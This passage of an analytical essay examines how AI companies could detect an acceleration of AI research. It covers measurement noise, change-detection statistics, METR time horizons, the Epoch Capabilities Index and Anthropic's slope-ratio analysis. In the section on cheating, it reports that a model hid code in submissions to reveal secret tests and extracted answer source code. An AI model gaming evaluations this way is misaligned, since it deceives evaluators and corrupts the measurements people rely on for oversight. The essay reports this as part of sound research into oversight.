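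Six months at five times the old pace is two and a half years' worth of progress, which the essay rounds up to three. At OpenAI's example of four weeks per generation, the company could make six and a half steps as large as the one from o1 to o3 before the condition was met. OpenAI does not say how many months "several" means. If it means three, the total is 15 months' worth of progress.

The essay calls its assumptions charitable, and Chan and colleagues' scenario supports this. In that scenario, the company has already made two and a half years' worth of progress when the pace becomes fivefold, before the sustained period begins. If OpenAI averaged the pace over six months, the condition would fire at month 17.4, after four years' worth of progress. If the pace had to stay at least fivefold for six months, the scenario would reach its impossible end point before the condition fired. The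 essay is therefore right that the condition fires very late, and "about three years" is closer to a low estimate than a high one.

The essay largely dismisses OpenAI's other indicator, a superhuman research-scientist agent, but either indicator is enough for a halt. In a scenario that begins with full automation, OpenAI should recognise such an agent at about month 0, more than a year before the lagging indicator fires. The delays in the table would then apply only if OpenAI failed to recognise the agent.

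### Noise in the measurements

Averaging would matter less if companies could use very short windows, but noise prevents this. Suppose that a new ECI record arrives every seven weeks, that scores scatter by 1.5 points around the trend, and that the trend suddenly steepens from 15 points a year to 30. An analyst fits a straight line to the releases since the change and compares its slope with the old slope. The standard error of the new slope, which is the typical size of its error, is

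s / (d × √(n(n² − 1)/12))

where s is the scatter, d is the time between releases in years and n is the number of releases. For three releases this comes to 7.9 points a year, about half the true difference of 15. For four it is 5.0. The next table gives the true difference in standard errors, which shows how clearly the change stands out. These numbers are also illustrative, and they assume that the first release comes on the day of the change and that the analyst knows the old slope exactly.

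| Releases since the change | Time since the change | Difference with scatter of 1.5 points | Difference with scatter of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2 months | 1.9 standard errors | 0.9 |
| 4 | 4.8 months | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 6.4 months | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 8.0 months | 5.6 | 2.8 |

If the scatter doubles, the trigger needs five releases instead of three, and the wait grows from about three months to six and a half. The signal from those five releases is slightly clearer than the signal from three was before.

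A company still has to decide how clear the signal must be before it sounds an alarm. With a threshold of 1.9 standard errors, chance alone will set off an alarm in about 3% of checks, or roughly once every five years if the company checks at every release. That threshold would catch a real doubling half the time at the third release and 86% of the time at the fourth. A threshold of three standard errors would reduce false alarms to about one a century, but it would catch the doubling only half the time at the fourth release.

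A sudden doubling is easier to detect than a gradual one. Suppose the ECI rose by 15 points a year before month 0 of Chan and colleagues' scenario, and rises with software progress alone. After six months, the best model would score only 1.5 points above the old trend, which is no more than a single release normally deviates from it. At month 9.5, when the pace has doubled, the best model would be 4.6 points above. Noise therefore hides the early acceleration, when a company would have the most time to respond.

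Measures of software progress are noisier still. The forum essay suggests that a fivefold acceleration might fall within the uncertainty, quoting Epoch's 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the doubling time of pretraining efficiency. Between two long-run estimates, a fivefold change would probably stand out, though a doubling might not. If the old and new pace were each this uncertain, with independent errors, chance would push the ratio between them above 2.3 only about one time in forty. But Epoch's interval rests on years of data, and an estimate from a few months would be much less precise, so the essay could still be right about a condition that lasts only "several months."

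In METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, a full year of faster progress was still not enough to show whether the pace had doubled.

### Fewer false alarms cost more delay

Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1950s as sequential change detection, the problem of quickly noticing a change in the process behind a stream of observations. E. S. Page proposed the best-known method, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), in 1954 for inspecting factory output.

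In the ECI example, the method uses the gain from each record to the next, which averages 2 points at the old pace and 4 at the new pace. The analyst subtracts 3, the halfway value, from each gain and adds the result to a running total. Whenever the total falls below zero, the analyst resets it to zero so that a long slow period cannot hide a later change. The alarm is triggered when the total passes a set limit. For example, gains of 4, 5, 2, 5 and 5 points bring the total to 1, 3, 2, 4 and then 6, so a limit of 5.1 triggers the alarm at the fifth release. At the old pace the total usually falls back to zero, but a run of large gains can still push it over the limit by chance.

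The next table uses a standard approximation. It assumes that gains scatter independently by 2 points, roughly what errors of 1.5 points in each of two scores would produce. The delay is an average for the case where the pace doubles suddenly while the running total is at zero.

| Limit | Average time between false alarms | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 points | 1 year | 3 months |
| 5.1 points | 10 years | 9 months |
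| 9.5 points | 100 years | 16 months |

The mathematician Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, when false alarms are rare, the shortest worst-case delay any method can achieve grows in proportion to the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, and that CUSUM achieves this minimum. Each tenfold cut in false alarms therefore adds roughly the same amount of delay, about seven months in this example.

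The constant in Lorden's result depends on the square of the ratio of the change to the scatter, so better measurement shortens the delay far more than a better limit does. If the analyst could halve the scatter in the gains to 1 point, for example by running each model on more benchmarks, the delay at one false alarm in ten years would fall from nine months to about three. More testing can't remove all the scatter, though, because some models really are bigger improvements than others.

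The example is simplified, and real detection could be faster or slower. If the scatter is mostly measurement error, the errors partly cancel, because overestimating one model makes the next gain look too small. CUSUM would then detect the change sooner than the table shows. But CUSUM needs a known old pace and a good guess at the new one, and AI developers have only a few years of comparable records. With seven or eight releases a year, nobody can verify from experience that a limit gives one false alarm in a decade.

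How many false alarms a company should accept depends on how disruptive each one is. An unnecessary two-week pause is far less disruptive than an indefinite halt, so a company could set a low trigger threshold for a short review and a higher one for a long pause.

### Delays before outsiders know

A company may also detect an acceleration long before anyone outside it can. OpenAI kept its record of its models' perplexity private until November 22, 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published it. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, a footnote to the post says progress on this measure accelerated steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation.

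Outsiders relying on a rate trigger could not have used this record earlier. If the bend had appeared in the spring, they would have learned of it at least five months after OpenAI could see it. That is about as long as the delay that averaging adds to Davidson's 18-month condition in the fast scenario. METR's assessment of Anthropic dated the faster pace from October 2025 and was published about a year later.

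Companies have reasons to publish late. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanks OpenAI for sharing them "at a real cost to itself". Even if governments required regular reports, the reporting interval would set a minimum delay.

### When a late alarm costs little

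A long delay does less damage when the acceleration is slow. Suppose the exponent in the scenario is 0.05 instead of 0.39, with the same pace before the acceleration. The pace then takes a little over six years to double. Davidson's 18-month condition fires 8.6 months after the doubling, compared with 6.3 months in the fast scenario, but by then the pace has risen to only 2.3 times its old level. It will not triple for another 16 months, so the company has time to act. In the fast scenario, the condition fired three months after the pace had tripled.

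A shortage of chips or experiments can also limit the damage. If the pace follows the fast scenario but is capped at three times its old level, the 18-month condition fires at month 17.6, almost five months after the pace levels off. Each further month of delay then allows three months' worth of progress at the old pace, which is serious, but that amount does not keep growing. If the cap is twice the old pace, the alarm fires a full 18 months after the pace doubles, and the pace never reaches Davidson's danger threshold.

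Steps that take a lot of time have a similar effect. If training a new model always takes at least three months, a six-month delay allows two more generations, compared with six if the cycle takes one month. Chan and colleagues warn that companies may shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, and nobody knows how far this can go.

A short surge can fail to trigger the 18-month condition. Suppose the pace triples at once and then fades as ideas run out, so that at month t it is 3/(1 + t/12) times the old pace, or one and a half times after a year. In the first 18 months the company makes 33 months' worth of progress at the old pace, just short of the 36 that the condition requires, so the condition is never met. The six-month condition fires after 3.7 months. Missing such a surge is less dangerous than missing a lasting acceleration, but the company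 would still have spent the first months of the surge at or near the pace that Davidson considers dangerous.

In Burtsev's model, the rate at which improvements amplify rises smoothly from zero as the reproduction number passes 1, so the earliest phase is the least urgent. Amplification then speeds up as research throughput grows and the development cycle shortens. An alarm that gives ample warning with a six-month cycle could therefore fire too late with a one-month cycle, even at the same reproduction number.

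## Which measure of AI progress to track

How late a rate trigger fires, and how often it fires falsely, depends heavily on the quality of its measurements. The main candidates available to companies and outside researchers are the efficiency of AI software, METR's 50% time horizon and the ECI. Some developers also keep a private version of the ECI. An ideal measure would keep rising as models improve, have a small error, be computable by outsiders, separate software progress from extra computing power, and be hard for developers to manipulate. No candidate meets all these criteria, and a flaw that makes a measure unusable for one kind of trigger can leave it usable for the other.

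### How a faulty measure misleads each trigger

The laboratory from the first section has a level trigger at 140 points and a rate trigger that requires a gain of 30 points in twelve months. With correct scores, the level trigger fires at month 30 and the rate trigger at month 36. The table shows what happens when the scores are wrong.

| Fault in the scores | Level trigger fires | Rate trigger fires |
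|---|---|---|
| None | Month 30 | Month 36 |
| Every score is 10 points too low | Month 36 | Month 36 |
| Scores cannot rise above 135 | Never | Never |
| Points above 130 count for half | Month 36 | Never |
| A better test set-up adds 15 points from month 12 on | Month 24 | Month 12, a false alarm |

If a measure understates progress by a constant amount, the level trigger fires late, but the rate trigger is unaffected because the bias cancels out when the laboratory subtracts one score from another. A ceiling on the measure's scores can stop both triggers from firing. A level trigger still works if its threshold is below the ceiling, but a rate trigger needs room on the scale above the point where the acceleration begins.

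The last two faults do more damage to the rate trigger. If the same progress earns fewer points near the top of the scale, the recorded pace stays at 15 points a year while the true pace doubles. If a new test set-up causes a one-time rise in scores, the recorded pace doubles a year before the real acceleration. The laboratory could correct this by retesting its older models with the new set-up.

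### Software efficiency

Software efficiency, which many papers call algorithmic efficiency, is the only candidate measure that by definition separates software from computing power. In a simple version from Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. When models pass one standard, analysts can keep using the measure by moving to a harder one.

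Estimates of its pace differ widely. The table converts those that Cunningham and colleagues collected into doubling times.

| What the estimate covers | Year of estimate | Yearly gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 2025 | 1.5-fold | 20.5 months |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2025 | 2.5-fold | 9.1 months |
| Pretraining | 2024 | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| All stages of training | 2025 | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months |
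| All stages of training | 2026 | 10-fold | 3.6 months |

Pretraining has the best data, but Epoch's interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months per doubling corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.8-fold and 6.3-fold.

Pretraining may also be the wrong stage to watch. Since reasoning models appeared in 2024, companies have put more effort into post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. If efficiency triples each year in pretraining and rises tenfold overall, pretraining accounts for slightly less than half of the progress. If the overall gain is only 3.5-fold, it accounts for almost 90%. A trigger based on pretraining could therefore miss a little of the acceleration or most of it. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because companies have published little about how gains from reinforcement learning grow with computing power.

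Gains in efficiency also depend on scale. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al.) cites a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger, though nobody had improved the transformer between the two runs. A company that buys more chips can thus record faster software progress without any new ideas, and this could set off its rate trigger. The company could avoid this by comparing old and new methods at the same scale, but it might then have to train models that it has no other use for.

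Outsiders also have only uncertain estimates of the computing power behind models released after 2024. Suppose efficiency triples each year and an analyst measures it over two years. If the analyst's estimate of the newest model's computing power is half the true value, the measured yearly gain is 4.2-fold. If the estimate is double the true value, the measured gain is 2.1-fold. The first result implies almost twice the pace of the second, so an ordinary error in one input can look like the doubling that would trigger Davidson's alarm.

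Efficiency is not very useful for a level trigger. Chan and colleagues point out that a score of 50% on some test could become cheaper every year while the best achievable score stays at 75%. Efficiency would then improve rapidly even though no model could do anything new.

### METR's time horizon

METR's measure is easier to interpret because it gives the length of task that a model can do. It also suits a level trigger, and the proposal to halt at a two-month horizon relies on it. But its growth rate depends on the start date the analyst chooses. When METR (2026) updated its estimates in January, the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The pace since 2024 was 2.2 times the pace since 2019 but only 1.5 times the pace since 2023, so a trigger set at twice the old pace would fire with the 2019 baseline and not with the 2023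 one. The forum essay *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

In its January update, METR also raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and removed or rewrote tasks that were confusing, easy to exploit or wrongly scored. It re-estimated 14 models on the new set, which guards against the false jump in the laboratory example.

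In March METR corrected an error in its statistical model, and the correction lowered the values for recent AI models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so at the 89-day pace it would make a level trigger fire about a month later. The effect on a rate is smaller. If the cut applied only to the last model in a two-year series, the doubling time would lengthen from 89 days to 93.

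#### Running out of hard tasks

Most benchmarks saturate when scores bunch near the maximum, but time horizon estimates become less certain, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. When a model solves the hardest tasks, METR cannot set an upper bound, so the confidence interval widens. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or about eleven months of progress at one doubling every 89 days. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical artifact.

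METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. Longer tasks are expensive because METR pays people at least $50 an hour to attempt them. One person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to do it.

#### Cheating

How evaluators score cheating can affect a model's measured time horizon more than the model's ability does. METR (2026) counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored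 such attempts. The lowest and highest figures are more than four doublings apart, which is over a year of progress at one doubling every 89 days.

Even under a consistent rule, a rate trigger could be wrong if some models cheat more often than others, because a change in the rate of cheating could look like a change in the pace of progress. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often, and METR believes that the prompts in the scaffold also affect the rate of cheating.

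#### Tests and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, but much real research has neither. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons therefore greatly overstate what AI can do inside companies, and that the gap is growing.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 allows a rough check of METR's benchmark. Between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to each month's two success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Both are far below METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. But the horizon doubled about every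 five months, close to the four-month doubling time on METR's chart. This suggests that the benchmark greatly overstates how long a research task agents can complete, but gives a nearly correct estimate of how fast that length is growing.

Naam's claim of a growing gap concerns an 80% success rate, and the same curves support it. They put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is hardly any growth, although these estimates are extrapolated to tasks far shorter than those in OpenAI's figures. Staff may also have given the agents different work as the models improved, so the success rates may not cover the same mix of tasks in both months.

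#### The newer suite

METR published new results on November 20, 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Its title, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities still grow exponentially, but models are weaker where the work needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

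The longer tasks raise the ceiling. The open-ended ones address Naam's complaint, but they need human judges, who are slower and may change their standards from one year to the next. Changing standards would harm a rate trigger in particular.

METR had already begun to rely on other tests. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) used five tasks, including a low-budget version of the contest to speed up NanoGPT's training. METR had access to the model for ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. Outsiders can check METR's calculations because it publishes its analysis code and raw data, but METR measures some models late and skips others for lack of capacity. Each missing model lengthens the gap between readings, which makes a rate trigger slower to fire.

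### The Epoch Capabilities Index and its private versions

The ECI combines many benchmarks, so a flaw in one affects it less. It can also outlast any single benchmark, because it can compare models that were tested on different ones. It works less well when a new model is too capable for most of the benchmarks to measure.

The formula for the ECI shows why. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and a slope of 0.2, about that of the steeper example in the first section. For a model at the benchmark's difficulty, five more index points raise the score from 50% to 73%. A model 15 points above the difficulty already scores 95%, and five more points raise its score only to 98%, or three more correct answers. Luck on a few questions therefore has a large effect on the capability estimate. The estimate's standard error grows from 1 point for a model at the benchmark's difficulty to 2.4 points for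 one 15 points above it and 3.8 points for one 20 points above it.

Faulty questions can also cap scores. Lee reports that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a once-popular test of general knowledge, contain errors, so scores stop near 93%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, an analyst who took a score of 93% at face value would place a model, however capable, no more than 13 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Only harder benchmarks can then show further progress.

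In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with 154.0 points and an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The interval extends nearly twice as far upward as downward, as one would expect if too few benchmarks were hard enough to limit the estimate from above. Its width of 7 points equals about half a year of progress. The early part of the trend is even less certain, with an interval 18 points wide for GPT-4, from March 2023. The choice of measure also affects the size of an acceleration. Epoch AI finds that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024 on the ECI, but by 40% in October 2024 on time horizons, so a trigger set at 1.5 times the old pace would have fired only on the ECI.

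The ECI does not separate software from computing power. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase, compute growth adds 9 to 10.5 points a year, and a yearly tripling of software efficiency adds about 7. The sum of 16 to 17.5 is somewhat above the 14 points a year that Epoch measures, but the share from each source matters more here. If software supplies two-fifths of the growth, it has to speed up about 3.4-fold before the pace of the ECI doubles. A trigger set at twice the old pace of the ECI would therefore detect faster software progress late.

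#### What the public index leaves out

Epoch can score only models it can test or whose developers publish results, and companies now hold their best models back for months. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026. METR could include them because it worked inside the company using the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had earlier published a speedup of 1.7 times and METR got 1.9 times after adding the unreleased models.

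Whether a measure tracks public or internal models affects the shape of the trend as well as its slope. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that someone who saw only public models could find a single jump at Claude Mythos and no faster growth otherwise. He thinks the internal models rule out that reading. An outsider using a rate trigger would have missed the acceleration or dismissed it as a one-off jump.

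Private indices also have weaknesses. METR warned that the AECI covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It estimated the speedup in capabilities on well-defined tasks at between 1.3 and 3 times. Cunningham and colleagues support the first warning, arguing that AI could rapidly improve at narrow, checkable work such as optimising code without improving much at other valuable work. A trigger based on a benchmark index would fire in that case. This may be the right result for a company worried about self-improvement, because narrow skills are enough to sustain the feedback loop.

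The second warning applies to Anthropic's policy. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports that the version in force since July 2026 sets a threshold of twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. But if the baseline period was slow, a ratio of 1.9 overstates the speedup over the fastest earlier pace, and Anthropic may not have reached the threshold yet.

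OpenAI also keeps an internal version of Epoch's measure. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), it has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. The 17% difference could come from faster progress, unreleased models or a different choice of benchmarks, and outsiders cannot tell which.

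Developers can influence scores through the harness, also called the scaffold. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, and 62.7% with a neutral harness. If a company adopted such a harness for its newest model only, the higher score would look like a burst of progress.

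### Choosing between the measures

| Measure | Saturates? | Error | Can outsiders compute it? | Separates software from computing power? | Can developers steer it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | Slowly | 1.8- to 6.3-fold a year for pretraining | Poorly, without data on training compute | Yes, except where gains depend on scale | Yes, by choosing the standard and which gains to count |
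| 50% time horizon | Yes, above 16 hours before the November update | 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 | METR can, with access to the model | No | Partly, through scaffolds and training on similar tasks |
| ECI | Yes, unless Epoch adds harder benchmarks | 7 points for Gemini 3 Pro, about half a year of progress | Yes, for released models | No | Partly, through harnesses and selective reporting |
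| Private versions of the ECI | As for the ECI | 1.5 to 2.8 times for Anthropic's speedup | No | No | Yes, by choosing benchmarks and models |

For a rate trigger, an index like the ECI is the best of these if an outside evaluator scores every model, including unreleased ones, with the same harness. Its error at the frontier was about half a year of progress, compared with almost a year for the time horizon. The company would also need to report its training compute, so the evaluator could see whether more chips explain a faster trend. METR had enough data to rule out that explanation at Anthropic.

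A level trigger needs a measure whose value is meaningful by itself. A company cannot tell from an ECI of 160 what a model can do in its laboratory, whereas a horizon of 40 hours at least describes a kind of work. The OpenAI figures suggest that the company should expect a much shorter horizon on its own research than on METR's chart, so it would do better to set the level using tasks from that research.

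### What companies would have to disclose

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 indicators that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Only the yearly improvement in compute efficiency measures the pace of progress directly. Four others provide less direct evidence of it: AI's scores on research tasks, trials that compare AI with people and with human-AI teams, staff surveys, and the number and performance of researchers.

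Five more measures show how far automation has gone: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, how the company divides its computing power, the share of research spending that goes to computing power, and which actions AI may take without approval. The remaining four concern oversight: how often monitoring catches deliberate sabotage in tests, how models behave in misalignment tests, how many defects end up in AI-written work, and how often AI systems try to subvert real research.

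Most of these would make poor rate triggers because they measure inputs or working habits. At OpenAI, agent time per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days of work per day, while the company's capability index rose only 17% faster than Epoch's. A trigger on agent use would have fired many times over. Headcount could mislead in the opposite direction, because Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable until automation is complete. These indicators are more useful for explaining an acceleration that an index has already shown.

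OpenAI says developers should have to track and publicly report indicators of self-improvement, and it divides its own indicators into inputs, the research process and outputs. Cunningham and colleagues are more specific about which numbers are missing. They ask for the training compute of models released after 2024, including the amount used in post-training, and for estimates of software efficiency at several scales. They also ask for total research spending and a price index that the company makes itself, since chip prices fall quickly while wages do not.

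Companies have reason to withhold some of this information. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. His objection applies to what is driving the speedup, and much less to scores. METR could still publish its main conclusions and the 1.9 ratio. An evaluator who received each new model's benchmark scores, training compute, completion date and harness could likewise publish a trend without revealing the company's methods.

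For the more sensitive indicators, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. Totals protect each company's secrets but make it harder to see when one company accelerates. If one of five companies doubled its pace and the others did not, the average would rise by only 20%.

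## Whether AI caused an observed acceleration

An index can show that AI progress has sped up, but not why. The cause matters because an acceleration from AI's own research may feed on itself, while one from a new training method or a larger model may level off. The trend has steepened twice since 2023, first in 2024 and again, among Anthropic's models, from about October 2025. Each case tests a trigger set at twice the old pace.

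### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI notes that the 90% acceleration in the ECI from April 2024 and the 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon from October 2024 both roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning. The timing matches only loosely, because the first reasoning models in Epoch's table of scores, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, five months after the ECI acceleration began.

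On these figures, a trigger set at twice the old pace would not have fired, although it would have come close on the ECI. A trigger that compares scores twelve months apart could have fired. In Epoch's table, the best score rose from 127.3 in April 2024 to 154.0 in November 2025, or 16.6 points a year. If that was 1.9 times the old pace, the old pace was about 8.7 points a year, and the trigger would have required a gain of about 17.5 points in twelve months. The best score rose by 19.5 points in the year to April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, so the trigger would have fired. Two months later, the twelve-month gain had dropped to 16.4 points, below the threshold.

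The trigger date also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a straight line from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, which rises only about 4 points a year, the trigger would have fired in September 2024.

Either alarm would have been false. AI wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025, and studies from around that time did not clearly show that AI sped up engineers. Davidson's rule would have handled the case better, because it calls for a full response only if AI is plausibly the cause. But the faster pace lasted, and a safety team that had planned its tests around the old pace would have fallen behind regardless of what caused the acceleration.

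The 2024 acceleration also affects which baseline to use for measuring later ones. On the ECI, human researchers came close to doubling the pace of progress with little help from AI, so a company that compares today's pace with a period before April 2024 could find a doubling after only a small further speedup. Anthropic's current policy avoids this by using the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much as its baseline. According to Mowshowitz, METR's assessment of Anthropic compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, so its ratio of 1.9 is in addition to the earlier acceleration.

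### Anthropic's slope ratio

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced a rate measure in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on the model's abilities and risks. The measure uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. The AECI draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic takes each model's best score and keeps only the models that beat all earlier ones. It then splits this series at a chosen model, called the breakpoint, fits a straight line to each part, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

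Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratio of the pace after the breakpoint to the pace before it ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, one model later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. A twofold trigger would therefore have fired with the Opus 4.6 breakpoint but not with the Opus 4.5 one.

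The higher ratio rests on very little data. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and announced Mythos Preview only two months apart, so the slope depends almost as much on those dates as on the scores. At 67.4 points a year, the later line rises about 11 points in those two months. The same rise would have given a ratio of about 2.9 if Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later, and more than 8 if it had done so a month earlier.

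Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models to check whether the ratio changed much. It also repeated the calculation using only the data available at each earlier release, because the newest model might always seem to break the trend before later models are released. Its greatest remaining doubt was the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could emphasise or play down Mythos Preview's strengths. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for the model, which widened the margin of error on its score.

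### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic accepted that its progress had bent upward, but gave four reasons why this was not a doubling caused by AI:

- It traced the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved said in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time.
- The slope looks backward. It records how fast Anthropic worked while building Mythos Preview, with help from earlier models, and cannot show how much Mythos Preview will speed up the next ones.
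- Staff reported large gains in their own productivity, but Anthropic estimated that these would less than double overall progress, because promising ideas still need computing power for tests at scale.
- Early reports that the model had made major research contributions on its own shrank when Anthropic followed them up. Some apparent discoveries turned out to be reliable execution of a plan that a person had specified.

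The first reason matters most, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic called it the most direct evidence it had but withheld the details because they would reveal sensitive research, although it gave more to outside reviewers. The interviews also don't rule out indirect help from AI. A researcher can have an idea without AI and still test it sooner because AI wrote the code for the experiment. AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, so it was probably already writing a good part of it while researchers worked on these advances.

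The second reason is a limitation of every rate trigger. Even if AI had caused the whole bend, the models responsible would have been Mythos Preview's predecessors. A company has to test its newest model, or watch staff work with it, to learn how that model will affect the pace of progress.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The company based this conclusion mainly on the model's level of capability. Staff had used the model extensively, and it did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones.

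### Outside interpretations

Some outside readers took the steeper slope at face value. At the old rate of 15.7 points a year, an 11-point rise in two months is more than eight months' worth of progress. The scores on Anthropic's chart suggest a smaller rise, from roughly 153 to 161, which is six or seven months' worth. That is still large, but a single jump does not establish a faster trend.

Anthropic's next model suggested that Mythos Preview's jump was a one-off. Claude Opus 4.7 came out days after Mythos Preview and scored only 1.0 point above the old trend line, which Anthropic now put at 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead. Mowshowitz concluded in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it could make use of its extra size. If so, the jump came largely from computing power, and a software-only measure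 would have recorded much less of it.

Model size and human research could both explain the acceleration, because the advances may have been ways to train a larger model well. If the advances had helped models of every size, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. But Opus 4.7 provides little evidence about whether Mythos Preview sped up research, because the two models were released too close together for one to have contributed much to the other.

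Public scores gave mixed evidence. Naam rescaled Mythos Preview's score to Epoch's public index and got a less impressive jump, but the rescaling may contain errors because his figure for an older model, Claude 3 Opus, does not match Epoch's. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a clear jump in one field, cybersecurity. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some commentators had judged the two models equal because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

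In the same analysis, 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious software flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May, just after Mythos Preview appeared. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for finding flaws, and earlier models were already good at finding them. Epoch AI therefore could not tell how much of the spike came from a better model and how much from more spending.

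### Later system cards

The first real test of whether the faster pace would continue came in June 2026 with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports an AECI score of 161.3, against 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. The gain of 2.4 points in nine weeks equals about 14 points a year, close to the old pace. Anthropic concluded that the old trend line had simply moved up by the size of the Mythos Preview jump, and considered this inconsistent with gains that compound from model to model.

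One more score cannot support so firm a conclusion. The 95% interval on each score is 7 to 8 points wide. If the errors were independent, the true change could be anywhere from a loss of 3 points to a gain of nearly 8. At twice the old pace, the gain would have been about 5 points, well within that range. The two models took many of the same tests, so their errors probably partly cancel, but probably not enough to rule out a doubling.

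The card also contains an example of a false acceleration. One of Anthropic's tests measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic found that earlier runs had used whichever type of processor was available, and reran the test on a single type. Mythos Preview's speedup rose from 42-fold to 61-fold in the rerun. Mythos 5 reached 70-fold, which is a 14% improvement on the corrected figure but would have appeared as a 64% improvement on the old one.

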